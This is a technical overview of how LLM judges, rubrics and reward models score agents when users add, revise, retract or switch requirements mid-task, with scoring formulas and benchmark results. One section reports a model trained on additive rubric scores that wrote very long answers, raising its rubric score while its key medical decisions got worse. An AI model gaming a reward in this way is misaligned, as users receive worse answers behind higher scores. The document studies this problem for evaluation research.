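# Specifying Evaluation Criteria for LLM Judges When User Objectives Change Mid-Task

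## How an LLM judge is told what a user wants

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's work against stated criteria. Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on a company that gives last year's revenue, compares the company with three rivals, includes a section on pricing, and runs to two pages at most. The judge gets those four requirements as its checklist. Halfway through, the user reads a draft and tells the agent to drop the pricing section. The agent deletes it, but nobody updates the checklist. The judge therefore marks the new draft down for lacking a pricing section, and would have given a higher score to a draft that kept the section against the user's instructions.

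It is common for users to change what they want during a task. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which concerns long tasks, gives the example of a user who changes the colour of an umbrella in a picture or removes a section from a report. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses scripted dialogues in which users reveal, revise and switch what they want. Both papers focus mainly on the agent doing the task, but the model that grades the agent has the same problem, because its criteria also came from the earlier request.

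The agent in this example is the *policy*, the model or agent whose work the judge scores. A *criterion* is one checkable statement about what good work must do or avoid, such as "the report compares three rivals". A *rubric* is a set of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge applies to one piece of work. A *reward model* produces scores used to train another model.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score responses. A reward model is a model whose scores are used for training, so a judge becomes a reward model once a developer trains on its scores. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) discusses both this prompted kind and the classical kind, which is a network fitted to people's preferences that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

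The *true objective* is what the user wants, whether or not the user has stated it. The *proxy objective* is the stated or learned objective that a system optimizes in its place. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) treats a rubric as a proxy objective and allows that the true objective may be incompletely specified or drift.

### Criteria in a reward model's weights

How hard it is to correct the checklist depends on where the developers keep it. In a classical reward model there is no checklist to open. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, usually with a guideline to follow, and training then adjusts the network $R$ until the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard loss for one pair:

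$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons and not as an absolute measuring device.

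Annotators supply the criteria through their choices, and the reward model receives only the prompt and the response at scoring time. Most preference datasets record which response annotators chose but not why, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything*. Many public datasets do not document the annotation criteria at all, and a model trained on them can end up favouring long answers over accurate ones. A customer service chatbot should perhaps be brief and a research assistant thorough, but moving a reward model from one standard to the other typically requires new preference data and another round of training.

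No one will retrain a classical reward model just because a user has dropped a pricing section. The model could still judge responses correctly if it reads the whole conversation and its annotators consistently preferred responses that followed the latest instruction, since that criterion still applies after the change. It is hard to tell from outside whether a given model has learned that criterion.

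Criteria can also be written as text rather than left implicit in the model's weights. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) uses the same kind of preference pairs to extract written criteria that people can read and edit. Yu and colleagues trained a reward model to take a written principle along with the prompt and candidate responses, so a developer can change the standard by editing the principle.

### Criteria in a fixed judging prompt

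A judging prompt is a template that a developer writes once and a program fills in for each case. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* collects several from the early literature. In one, the judge receives a news article and a summary, and rates the summary from 1 to 5 on named dimensions. In another, it receives two summaries and only has to pick the better one. Yan recommends scoring a single response on fairly objective criteria, such as faithfulness to a source, and comparing two responses on subjective ones, such as tone.

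An LLM judge gets its information about the user from the slots in its prompt template. The template in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) has one slot for the user's intent and another for the conversation, and its criteria include alignment with that intent, usefulness and clarity. These criteria are general enough to still apply when a user changes the task, for example by dropping a section from a report, but the contents of the intent slot can become outdated. If a program fills that slot from the opening request and never updates it, the judge receives an old intent alongside a conversation that contradicts it. The template's alignment criterion at least refers the judge to the chat history, whereas a template without such a line would give the judge no guidance on which to follow.

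Finding out what a reworded prompt does takes longer than the few minutes needed to reword it. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a benchmark that includes telecom support conversations, the judge gave different verdicts on different runs about whether an agent had resolved a task by transferring the customer to a human. The original instruction allowed a transfer "only if absolutely necessary". The developers added the cases in which a transfer is mandatory, such as a locked SIM card. This settled two of the disputed cases, but the judge still gave split verdicts on three SIM-lock cases.

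### Criteria in a rubric for one task

A rubric for a single task can include the revenue figure and the three rivals, which a general prompt cannot. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe general principles as a prior over criteria, fixed before any request is seen, and a task's rubric as the result of conditioning that prior on the request.

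Experts write some of these rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, or nearly ten criteria per dialogue. Few projects can afford that much expert work.

Language models also write many of the criteria given to judges. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, then trained a small policy on the resulting scores. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, the policy scored 35.9% when trained with these rubrics, 34.8% with human-written rubrics, and 32.0% with machine-written rubrics produced without a reference answer. A model can apparently replace an expert in writing criteria if it has a reliable source to work from. In their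 wider experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each prompt required.

The user can also help write the criteria. In Masters and colleagues' scheme, a manager agent asks the user a few questions and turns the answers into weighted criteria.

The judge then sees the request, the response and the criteria, often one criterion per call. Changing a criterion requires editing a line of text but no retraining. Somebody has to make that edit, though, and most of these rubrics reflect the request as it stood when the writer read it. The consultation in ARCANE happens once, before any work begins.

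A judge can keep careful records of a conversation without accounting for changes in what the user wants. *MAS-Gate* (2026) includes a judging prompt for VitaBench, a benchmark of assistants that use tools. The judge reads a long conversation in windows of ten turns, with an overlap of two, and carries the status of each criterion forward from one window to the next. It updates whether each criterion is satisfied, but the list of criteria stays the same.

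### Criteria in a record updated at each turn

The alternative is to store the *requirement state*, the full set of goals and constraints in force at a given moment, and to revise it after every user message. *StateWise* (2026) reduces messages to a few kinds of edit. A user can add a constraint, amend one, or revoke one, as when they drop the pricing section. They can also switch to an unrelated request and come back. The dialogues in *StateWise* are scripted, with at most three constraints active at once, so a program can check every reply exactly.

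Real user messages can be ambiguous. *Take It From Here* (2026), which replays the history of coding projects event by event, has an operation for these that opens an issue and keeps the last established requirement in force, without guessing what the user meant. Each new state lists the events that support it, so anyone can trace a requirement to its origin.

A model usually writes the record of what the user wants. In *StateWise*, the model that answers the user also generates the state. Yang and colleagues use a separate model, which must write out the full current requirement after each message. During that model's training, an LLM judge scores what it writes partly on whether withdrawn requirements are gone. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained generator writes a new rubric from the current context at every turn of a supportive conversation,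 rather than keeping a running list. The judge scores all the candidate replies for that turn against the rubric.

A record of this kind lets the judge see criteria that are only minutes old, and updating them takes no effort from anyone. But it requires extra computation at every turn and adds a new source of error. If the model misreads a message, a wrong criterion enters the record without anyone's approval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect downstream agent cannot recover from a mistake at this step.

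### From verdicts to a score

With a rubric in hand, the usual scoring procedure is short. The judge checks each criterion $k$ separately and returns a verdict $y_k$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program multiplies each verdict by the criterion's weight $w_k$, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If all the weights are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1. The division makes scores comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length or total weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The calculation below applies those weights to the out-of-date checklist for the company report.

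| Criterion | Weight | Draft without pricing section | Draft with pricing section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives last year's revenue correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares three rivals | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a section on pricing | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs to two pages at most | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | 2.7 | 2.0 / 2.7 = 0.74 | 2.7 / 2.7 = 1.00 |

The weights matter because several minor criteria can together outweigh an important one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If every criterion counts the same, the wrong answer scores higher. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem because a response gets credit several times for one property.

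Suppose someone deletes the pricing criterion. The remaining weights sum to 2.0 and both drafts score 1.00, so the agent no longer loses points for obeying the user, but it doesn't gain any either. The judge needs a criterion against the pricing section to score the right draft higher, and there is more than one way to count such a criterion toward the score.

A criterion that describes a fault can be given a negative weight, say −0.9. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds this weight to the numerator when the judge finds the fault, and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, because that sum is the highest achievable score. If the fault is including an unwanted section, and two drafts both earn the full 2.0 points of positive weight, the draft without the section scores 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 and the draft with it scores (2.0 − 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.55. A response with enough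 faults can score below zero under this rule, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) notes. The version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) limits the score to between 0 and 1.

The other way keeps every weight positive and counts avoiding a fault as a success. Gunjal and colleagues word the criteria this way ("the response avoids misinformation") and give such items a weight of 0.9. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge reports whether the fault is present, and the program flips the verdict. Either version gives the two drafts weighted averages of 2.9 / 2.9 = 1.00 and 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69.

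The drafts rank in the same order under both conventions, but under the second the penalty is smaller and a blank page scores much higher. A blank page meets the length limit and has no pricing section, so it scores 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 with the negative weight and 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41 with the positive one.

The judge can also score a draft without a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge all the criteria at once, labeled by importance, and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave their best results overall. A weighted sum is easier to inspect, though, because it shows which criteria lowered the draft's score, and this helps when looking for an outdated one.

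### Three uses of the score

Development teams use judges to measure quality. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives sample criteria for a refund request, including that the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. A *stale criterion*, one the judge still applies although the user no longer holds it, makes the score wrong, so a team may choose the worse of two agents. The error doesn't affect the user's report, however, and a team that kept the transcripts can correct the criterion and score them again.

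The harm is more immediate when the verdict determines whether an agent stops or continues. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command that has a small model check the user's completion condition after each turn. If the condition does not yet hold, the agent starts another turn. The grader in Anthropic's *Define outcomes* applies a written rubric and returns an explanation of what passed and failed for the agent to use in its next attempt. If such a grader still has the old checklist, it will report a missing pricing section, and the agent may well put the section back. An agent can also stop before it has done what the user now wants, because the work already meets the old condition. Judges that pick the best of several drafts, a use that Liu and colleagues describe for reward models, can discard the one draft that followed the user's change.

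When the score is a training reward, training builds the error into the policy, so it persists after the task. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy satisfies criterion $k$. With positive weights, the expected score is $\sum_k w_k p_k / \sum_k w_k$, so raising $p_k$ by 0.1 adds $0.1\,w_k / \sum_k w_k$, however easy the criterion is and whether or not the user still cares about it. For the pricing section, the increase is about 0.026. If the same error occurs in many training tasks, training consistently rewards the policy for ignoring users who withdraw requests.

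*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubric scores for medical questions. The criteria were not stale, but adding up their points let easy ones make up for a missed decision. The model's score on HealthBench's case-by-case rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria were kept out of training and test whether the response gets the key decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text. Two judges that saw the answers without any rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

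## How objectives change during a task and how agents cope

Besides dropping the pricing section, the user could mention that the figures should be in euros, ask for five rivals instead of three, or tell the agent to turn the report into slides. Each change requires a different update to the judge's checklist, and agents handle some much worse than others.

### Four kinds of change

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville describe what the user wants at turn $t$ with four items:

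$$\mathcal{I}_t = (f_t,\; C_t,\; C_t^{\text{rev}},\; y_t)$$

The function $f_t$ is the task, such as finding a restaurant. Its arguments, $C_t$, are the details that specify the task, such as the city and the cuisine. $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ is the part of $C_t$ that the user has told the agent so far. The correct answer, $y_t$, might be a number for a maths problem or a set of tests for a coding task.

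In a *reveal*, the user states a requirement they already had but had not mentioned. Someone asks for a good restaurant in New York, then adds that they are vegan. The function and the arguments stay the same, and only the revealed part grows:

$$f_t = f_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = C_{t-1}, \qquad C_{t-1}^{\text{rev}} \subseteq C_t^{\text{rev}}$$

A reveal gives the agent new information about the user's objective without changing the objective. For example, if a user mentions being vegan partway through a task, a steakhouse was already the wrong recommendation, but the agent had no way of knowing.

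In a *revision*, the user replaces the value of an earlier requirement, say New York with Brooklyn. The function stays the same, and so does the number of revealed arguments, but at least one argument has a new value:

$$f_t = f_{t-1}, \qquad |C_t^{\text{rev}}| = |C_{t-1}^{\text{rev}}|, \qquad c_{i,t} \neq c_{i,t-1} \text{ for some } i$$

This does change the objective. A restaurant in Manhattan was a correct answer one turn ago and is now a wrong one.

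In a *goal switch*, the user moves to a different task, so $f_t \neq f_{t-1}$. For example, a user who has found a restaurant now wants to book a table. The agent has to keep the values of arguments that the two tasks share and discard the rest of what it has learned. In this case, the table should still be in Brooklyn and the food still vegan.

The model does not cover *retractions*, in which the user withdraws an earlier requirement. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) includes them in InterruptBench, a test of agents that operate websites. The notation extends easily to retractions by removing the withdrawn argument $c$, so that $C_t = C_{t-1} \setminus \{c\}$.

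The table applies the four kinds to the company report.

| Change | What the user asks for | Does the objective change? | Repair to the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Figures in euros, which they forgot to mention | No | Add a criterion |
| Revision | Five rivals in place of three | Yes | Replace the number |
| Retraction | No pricing section after all | Yes | Delete the criterion or reverse it |
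| Goal switch | Slides for the board | Yes | Write new criteria and keep those that carry over |

The table gives two repairs for a retraction because deleting the criterion is only sometimes enough. In InterruptBench, the user starts with an unnecessary filter and then lifts it, so a result that happens to pass the filter is still fine. Deleting the criterion isn't enough for the pricing section, because the user wants that section removed.

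It isn't always clear from a message which kind of change the user is making. A user who asks for euros may have forgotten to say so earlier, or may have only just thought of it. The judge needs the same new criterion either way, but its scores for earlier drafts were too high if the user wanted euros all along, and right at the time if the wish is new. InterruptBench's revisions are similarly ambiguous, because the user is correcting a mistaken first request and the true objective may never have changed. None of these definitions depends on why the user changed, so a wish that the agent talked the user into counts like any other. There are other schemes, including the requirement types in *GitHarness*, but these four kinds cover the experiments on how agents cope.

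### How much accuracy agents lose

Grading an agent on a changing request requires knowing the right answer to the final request. Tack and colleagues ensure this by working backwards. They take a problem with a known answer, have a model split it into a function and arguments, and use that as the final state of a conversation. They then invent a history that leads to it. For a revision, a model makes up a wrong value that the user later corrects. For a goal switch, it makes up an earlier, related task.

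One of their source questions describes a National Historic Landmark and asks what the ancient village there is called. The landmark dates back to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet and lies about 35 miles from Santa Fe's airport. In a rebuilt version, the user could first ask how long the trail is, then ask for the village's name but give the wrong date, A.D. 1400, and then correct the date. By the last turn, the user wants what the original question asked for, so the original answer still applies.

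The main experiment uses two reveals, two revisions and two goal switches, which makes seven turns with the opening request. GPT 5.5 lost accuracy on all four sets of problems:

| Problems | Whole request at once | Seven-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| BrowseComp+ (search) | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 86.0% | 80.0% |

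All nine models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points on the maths problems, which is the most striking result because models normally almost never get these problems wrong. Losses on software repair varied much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none, while the scores of GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. GPT 5.1 repeatedly used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so its zero is probably due as much to that limit as to misunderstanding the user. There were only 50 software tasks, so GPT 5.5's six-point loss amounts to three tasks.

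Goal switches lowered maths scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% on GSM8K with two reveals and nothing else, 97.0% with two revisions, and 87.5% with two switches. The database problems show the same pattern. Search is the exception. Two reveals lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%, while two revisions or two switches lowered it by only a few points. Perhaps an agent that starts searching with half the clues fills its context with irrelevant results, though the experiment didn't test this.

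Tack and colleagues found that changes lowered GPT 5.1's score on maths conversations and extra turns alone did not, at least in seven-turn conversations. The model scored 87.0% with four turns and one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when the user added three turns that repeated things without changing anything, and 82.0% with seven turns and two changes of each kind.

A newer benchmark, IntentFlux, adds withdrawn requirements and much longer conversations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, build each conversation from add, delete and replace edits. They keep a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent that misses the retraction can't pass by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the 125 tasks when it got the final request directly and 18.4% in the hardest conversations. The other seven models fell from around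 60% to between 19% and 26%. IntentFlux also controls for length. When the user gave the whole request first and then only confirmed it for the same number of turns, the mean score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversation with changes.

Some of these failures have causes other than the agent obeying an old requirement. When Zhang and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that agents often did leave out what the user had withdrawn. When the user replaced a requirement, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong slot of a function call. Telling the agent what the user currently wants helps, but results remain below those with a single message. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database problems with goal switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% with a single message.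 In IntentFlux, supplying the true final requirements raised one model's mean score from 0.367 to 0.549, compared with 0.778 with a single message. The old conversation was still in the context in both tests, which is probably part of the problem.

Following a change in what a user wants also seems to be a different skill from finding out what they wanted in the first place. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) compares several methods for resolving misunderstandings with users, with and without such changes. Every method succeeded less often on every benchmark when the user's wants changed.

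Training can recover some of the loss. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on rebuilt maths conversations for fewer than 50 steps, with a reward for the right answer at the last turn. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on changing requests and from 94% to 95% on ordinary ones. This is a preliminary result with one small model and one kind of problem. The reward was also always correct, because it came from the known answer.

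### Changes that arrive while the agent is working

In those conversations, the user waits for a reply before changing anything. InterruptBench interrupts the agent while it is clicking through a website. It uses 165 tasks on a shopping site, a forum, a map, a code-hosting site and a content management system. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an opening request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a follow-up message that restored the original task.

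The agent first carries out the opening request to the end, and the program counts its actions. The program then replays the first 60% of those actions, delivers the follow-up message and lets the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrives after the twelfth. Nothing resets when the message arrives, so a filled-in form stays filled in.

Zou and colleagues report the results as a success curve. Let $\tau_i$ be the number of actions that the agent needs after the message to complete task $i$, and let $N$ be the number of tasks. Then

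$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

is the share of tasks that the agent completes within $k$ actions of the message. When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Mistral Large 3 reached about 23% within 30. The curves for all the models climb quickly and flatten at around ten actions, so an agent that is going to adapt mostly does so soon.

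Each curve comes with a baseline, in which the same agent never receives the message but still has to meet the final goal. The baseline shows how often an agent can pass without knowing about the change at all. For Claude Opus 4.5, the counts of successful runs give these rates:

| Message | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
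| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

(Two captions in the paper's appendix swap the labels for "only the baseline succeeded" and "only the interrupted run succeeded". The table follows the main text, which agrees with the success curves.)

Agents that miss a revision almost always fail, but those that miss a retraction still pass almost a third of the time, even though the instructions for writing the messages required each message to change the right answer. Presumably some of the withdrawn constraints didn't affect the right answer, or the agent failed to follow them anyway. The 52% success rate therefore overstates how well Opus handles retractions, and the 21-point gap over the baseline is a better measure. IntentFlux avoids this problem by discarding withdrawn requirements that don't affect the grade.

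In one InterruptBench experiment, success rises with the number of interruptions because each message supplies something the agent needs. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no interruptions and 42% with three. This result seems to contradict the others because its baseline is different: an agent that gets no messages is working on the wrong task. Tack and colleagues compare a changing request with one that was complete from the start, and find that changes hurt performance.

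It is less clear whether late changes are worse than early ones. Opus did better when the message came at 80% of the path (57%) than at 20% (47%). Zou and colleagues conclude that large models cope well with late interruptions and smaller ones badly. But their table has identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error, so the claim about smaller models is shaky. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse for coding agents. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 20 points lower for late changes than for early ones, and some weaker models did slightly better with late changes.

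*SWE-Shift* covers the newest models of any of these tests, and its design isolates the effect of a change well. A program saves the agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed runs and 25% of the changed ones, and all 17 systems did worse after a change. However, only three of the twelve families of changes concern what the agent has to do: a newly disclosed constraint, corrective feedback and a revised goal. The others alter code, tools or evidence, so the overall success rates don't measure how agents cope with users who change their minds. Thirteen of the 17 systems scored zero on newly disclosed constraints, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16%. This measure normally requires success in both continuations.

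One run in *SWE-Shift* shows that outdated tests can miss bad work. GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, when a collaborator added a new interface to the code. The agent used the interface at first, then removed it. All 39 original tests passed, and only a check written for the changed situation detected the removal.

### How long recovery takes

An agent can respond to a new instruction and still not act on it. In an InterruptBench task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asks it to start from a different place. In a failed run, the old starting point stayed in the route form, and the agent reported times for the wrong journey.

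*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures these steps separately in 315 customer service tasks across banking, retail and air travel. In each task, a simulated customer moves through an ordered list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. After each goal switch, the benchmark counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it makes its first relevant tool call, and until it achieves the goal.

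Suppose the customer switches goals at turn 10. The agent acknowledges the switch at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15. The recovery times, counted in turns from the switch, are (2, 3, 5). An event that never happens has a recovery time of infinity.

The benchmark counts a switch as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human, regardless of the other two times. An agent with times of (2, ∞, ∞) has therefore recovered, even though it did nothing about the new goal after acknowledging it. GPT-4o recovered from 92% of the switches in the new airline tasks, but its task success score there, which gives partial credit, was about 60%.

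The three main models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now far behind the frontier, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. Gemini's 48.6%, which the abstract contrasts with GPT-4o's 92%, deserves particular caution because, according to the appendix, the team ran out of credits to assess Gemini's recovery on those tasks.

### Scoring against a final goal known in advance

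All of these tests need reliable grades even though the objective changes, so their designers decide beforehand what the final objective will be. Tack and colleagues end every conversation at the original problem, and the original checker grades the last answer. They also had a model solve both the original question and the rebuilt one, and normally kept the example only if the two answers matched. InterruptBench also returns to the original task. In IntentFlux, a program applies the edits one by one and passes the resulting list of requirements to the grader. Huang and colleagues write checks for the situation after the change and confirm that a solution that ignores the change fails them.

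*AgentChangeBench* fixes the sequence of goals, but its timing measurements depend on an LLM judge, which reads the finished transcript and marks where each switch, acknowledgment and outcome occurred. This task is close to detecting a change in goals, except that the judge's prompt already lists the goals.

A goal known in advance makes grading objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the conversation tests what the designers intended. In the sample run that Rana and colleagues print, the script has the customer unlock a card and then dispute a charge, but the simulated customer asks for both in the first message and later asks about wire transfer limits, which are not in the script. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent in a live environment and found that its partial-credit score fell by 0.103 when the request changed along the way. The gap disappeared if the simulated user restated the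 complete final request at the end, because the restatement told the agent what it was supposed to work out.

Grading only the last turn, as Tack and colleagues do, also leaves out much of the interaction, so an agent could misread every earlier message and still get full marks. Real users don't converge on a goal that somebody wrote down in advance, so what they want at the end may be recorded only in the conversation.

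The grader in these tests has the right criteria from the start, so the tests measure whether the agent follows a change but not whether a judge with an outdated checklist would notice it.

### Whether judges notice a change

No published test appears to measure whether an LLM judge notices that a user has changed the objective. Existing benchmarks for judges, some of which use long conversations or agent runs, generally supply the task. The judging prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) has one slot for the instruction and one for the record of what the agent did. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) includes the task instruction with each case, yet still describes current LLM judges as unreliable on long runs.

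*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest benchmark. It tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one assistant makes a single mistake at one turn. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn and names the type of mistake. One of the seven types is forgetting an instruction, where the user sets a rule early on and the assistant breaks it later. None of the types involves a user who changes or withdraws the rule. A judge that always enforced the first instruction it saw would do well on the forgotten-instruction items, but it would also penalize an agent for obeying a retraction.

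*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdict follows its criteria at all. It keeps a medical conversation and a response fixed and reverses the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped as expected for only 16.8% of the responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. These rates may partly reflect how a small language model reversed the criteria. A response that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so a careful judge would return the same verdict twice. The rates are low even with some allowance for that. But the judge receives the new criterion directly, so it doesn't have to detect a change in the conversation.

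A side experiment by Tack and colleagues is more informative about detection, although it tested an agent. After each turn of a maths conversation, they asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a separate judge compared its answer with the user's actual goal. The model was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% of the time after two goal switches. An LLM judge that reads a transcript also has to work out the user's current goal before it can score anything. It may well do worse, since these were short conversations about school maths, and GPT 5.1 had no outdated checklist in its prompt that conflicted with the current goal.

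A direct test would not be hard to build from IntentFlux. Its designers already know which withdrawn requirements affect the grade. They could write one answer that obeys such a requirement and one that ignores it, then show both to a judge along with the transcript and the opening checklist. The share of cases in which the judge prefers the first answer would measure how often a stale criterion determines the verdict.

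## Why criteria written in advance go out of date

Criteria written before the work begins go out of date because people figure out some of what they want only by looking at outputs, and because users change their requests while the rubric stays the same.

### Working out criteria by grading

*Criteria drift* is the change in a person's criteria caused by grading outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) noticed the effect while testing EvalGen, an interface that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and named it in *Who Validates the Validators?*

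EvalGen starts from a prompt and its outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, either as Python code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the candidate whose results best match those grades. This works well only if the developer grades by the same standard throughout.

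Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes. In the task, GPT-3.5 Turbo read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each, excluding hashtags. Most participants began with criteria suggested by GPT-4, and two graded some outputs first.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted new criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output that listed an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink the purpose of the hashtag rule after noticing that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others just "Nike".

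When a grade and a criterion disagreed, some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Grading for consistency makes the grades a worse guide to what the person wants, and EvalGen uses those grades to select its checks. Participants couldn't add a criterion in the middle of grading, so they had to finish the round and start another. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave a median answer of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

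Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw. The two participants relaxed the proper-noun rule to suit what GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to produce, and might have kept the strict rule if a better model had always followed it. A rubric can therefore go out of date when a team changes its model or prompt, even if everyone still wants the same thing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would let people settle their criteria, since new outputs keep raising new cases, and they conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before grading. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people doing one short task, with no comparison group that got extra time to think without seeing more outputs.

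In the proper-noun case, the edited rubric doesn't show whether the two participants' true objective changed. They may have always been happy with "most" and written the rule more strictly than they meant it, in which case the new rule is a better proxy. Or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

### How people revise their rubrics

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers), ten lay users and five language models write criteria from a prompt alone, then revise or add to them after reading three outputs. Each group produced about as many criteria in the second stage as in the first.

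Some of the later criteria corrected real faults, as when one dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an output recommended them. Others simply described what the outputs already contained. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting beforehand and an average of 1.4 afterwards, including one that asked for a bulleted list of foods. Szymanski and colleagues raise the possibility that this is overfitting, with evaluators anchoring on whatever they had read. The language models were particularly prone to this and did not add criteria for things that were missing or wrong. A later rubric therefore isn't always better, and if a team lets a model revise one from a set of outputs, the new rubric may just reward what those outputs already do.

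The tool in Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), *iRULER*, has one screen for writing a rubric and another for applying it to a text. An LLM judge scores the text, explains each score and suggests changes. The tool applies the same treatment to the rubric, using a "rubric of rubrics" that asks whether the criteria fit the task, whether the levels are distinct and whether the wording is descriptive. Two controlled experiments tested the screens separately against two simpler kinds of feedback:

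| Feedback | Gain in essay score (48 people) | Final rubric score (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| General comments | 16.2 | 78.4 |
| Rubric scores without explanations | 23.8 | 79.7 |
| iRULER | 30.8 | 86.3 |

Essays did not improve significantly more with iRULER than with unexplained rubric scores. An LLM judge using the rubric of rubrics scored the final rubrics, and participants had been revising to get higher scores from much the same judge. However, a judge without that rubric also scored the iRULER group highest.

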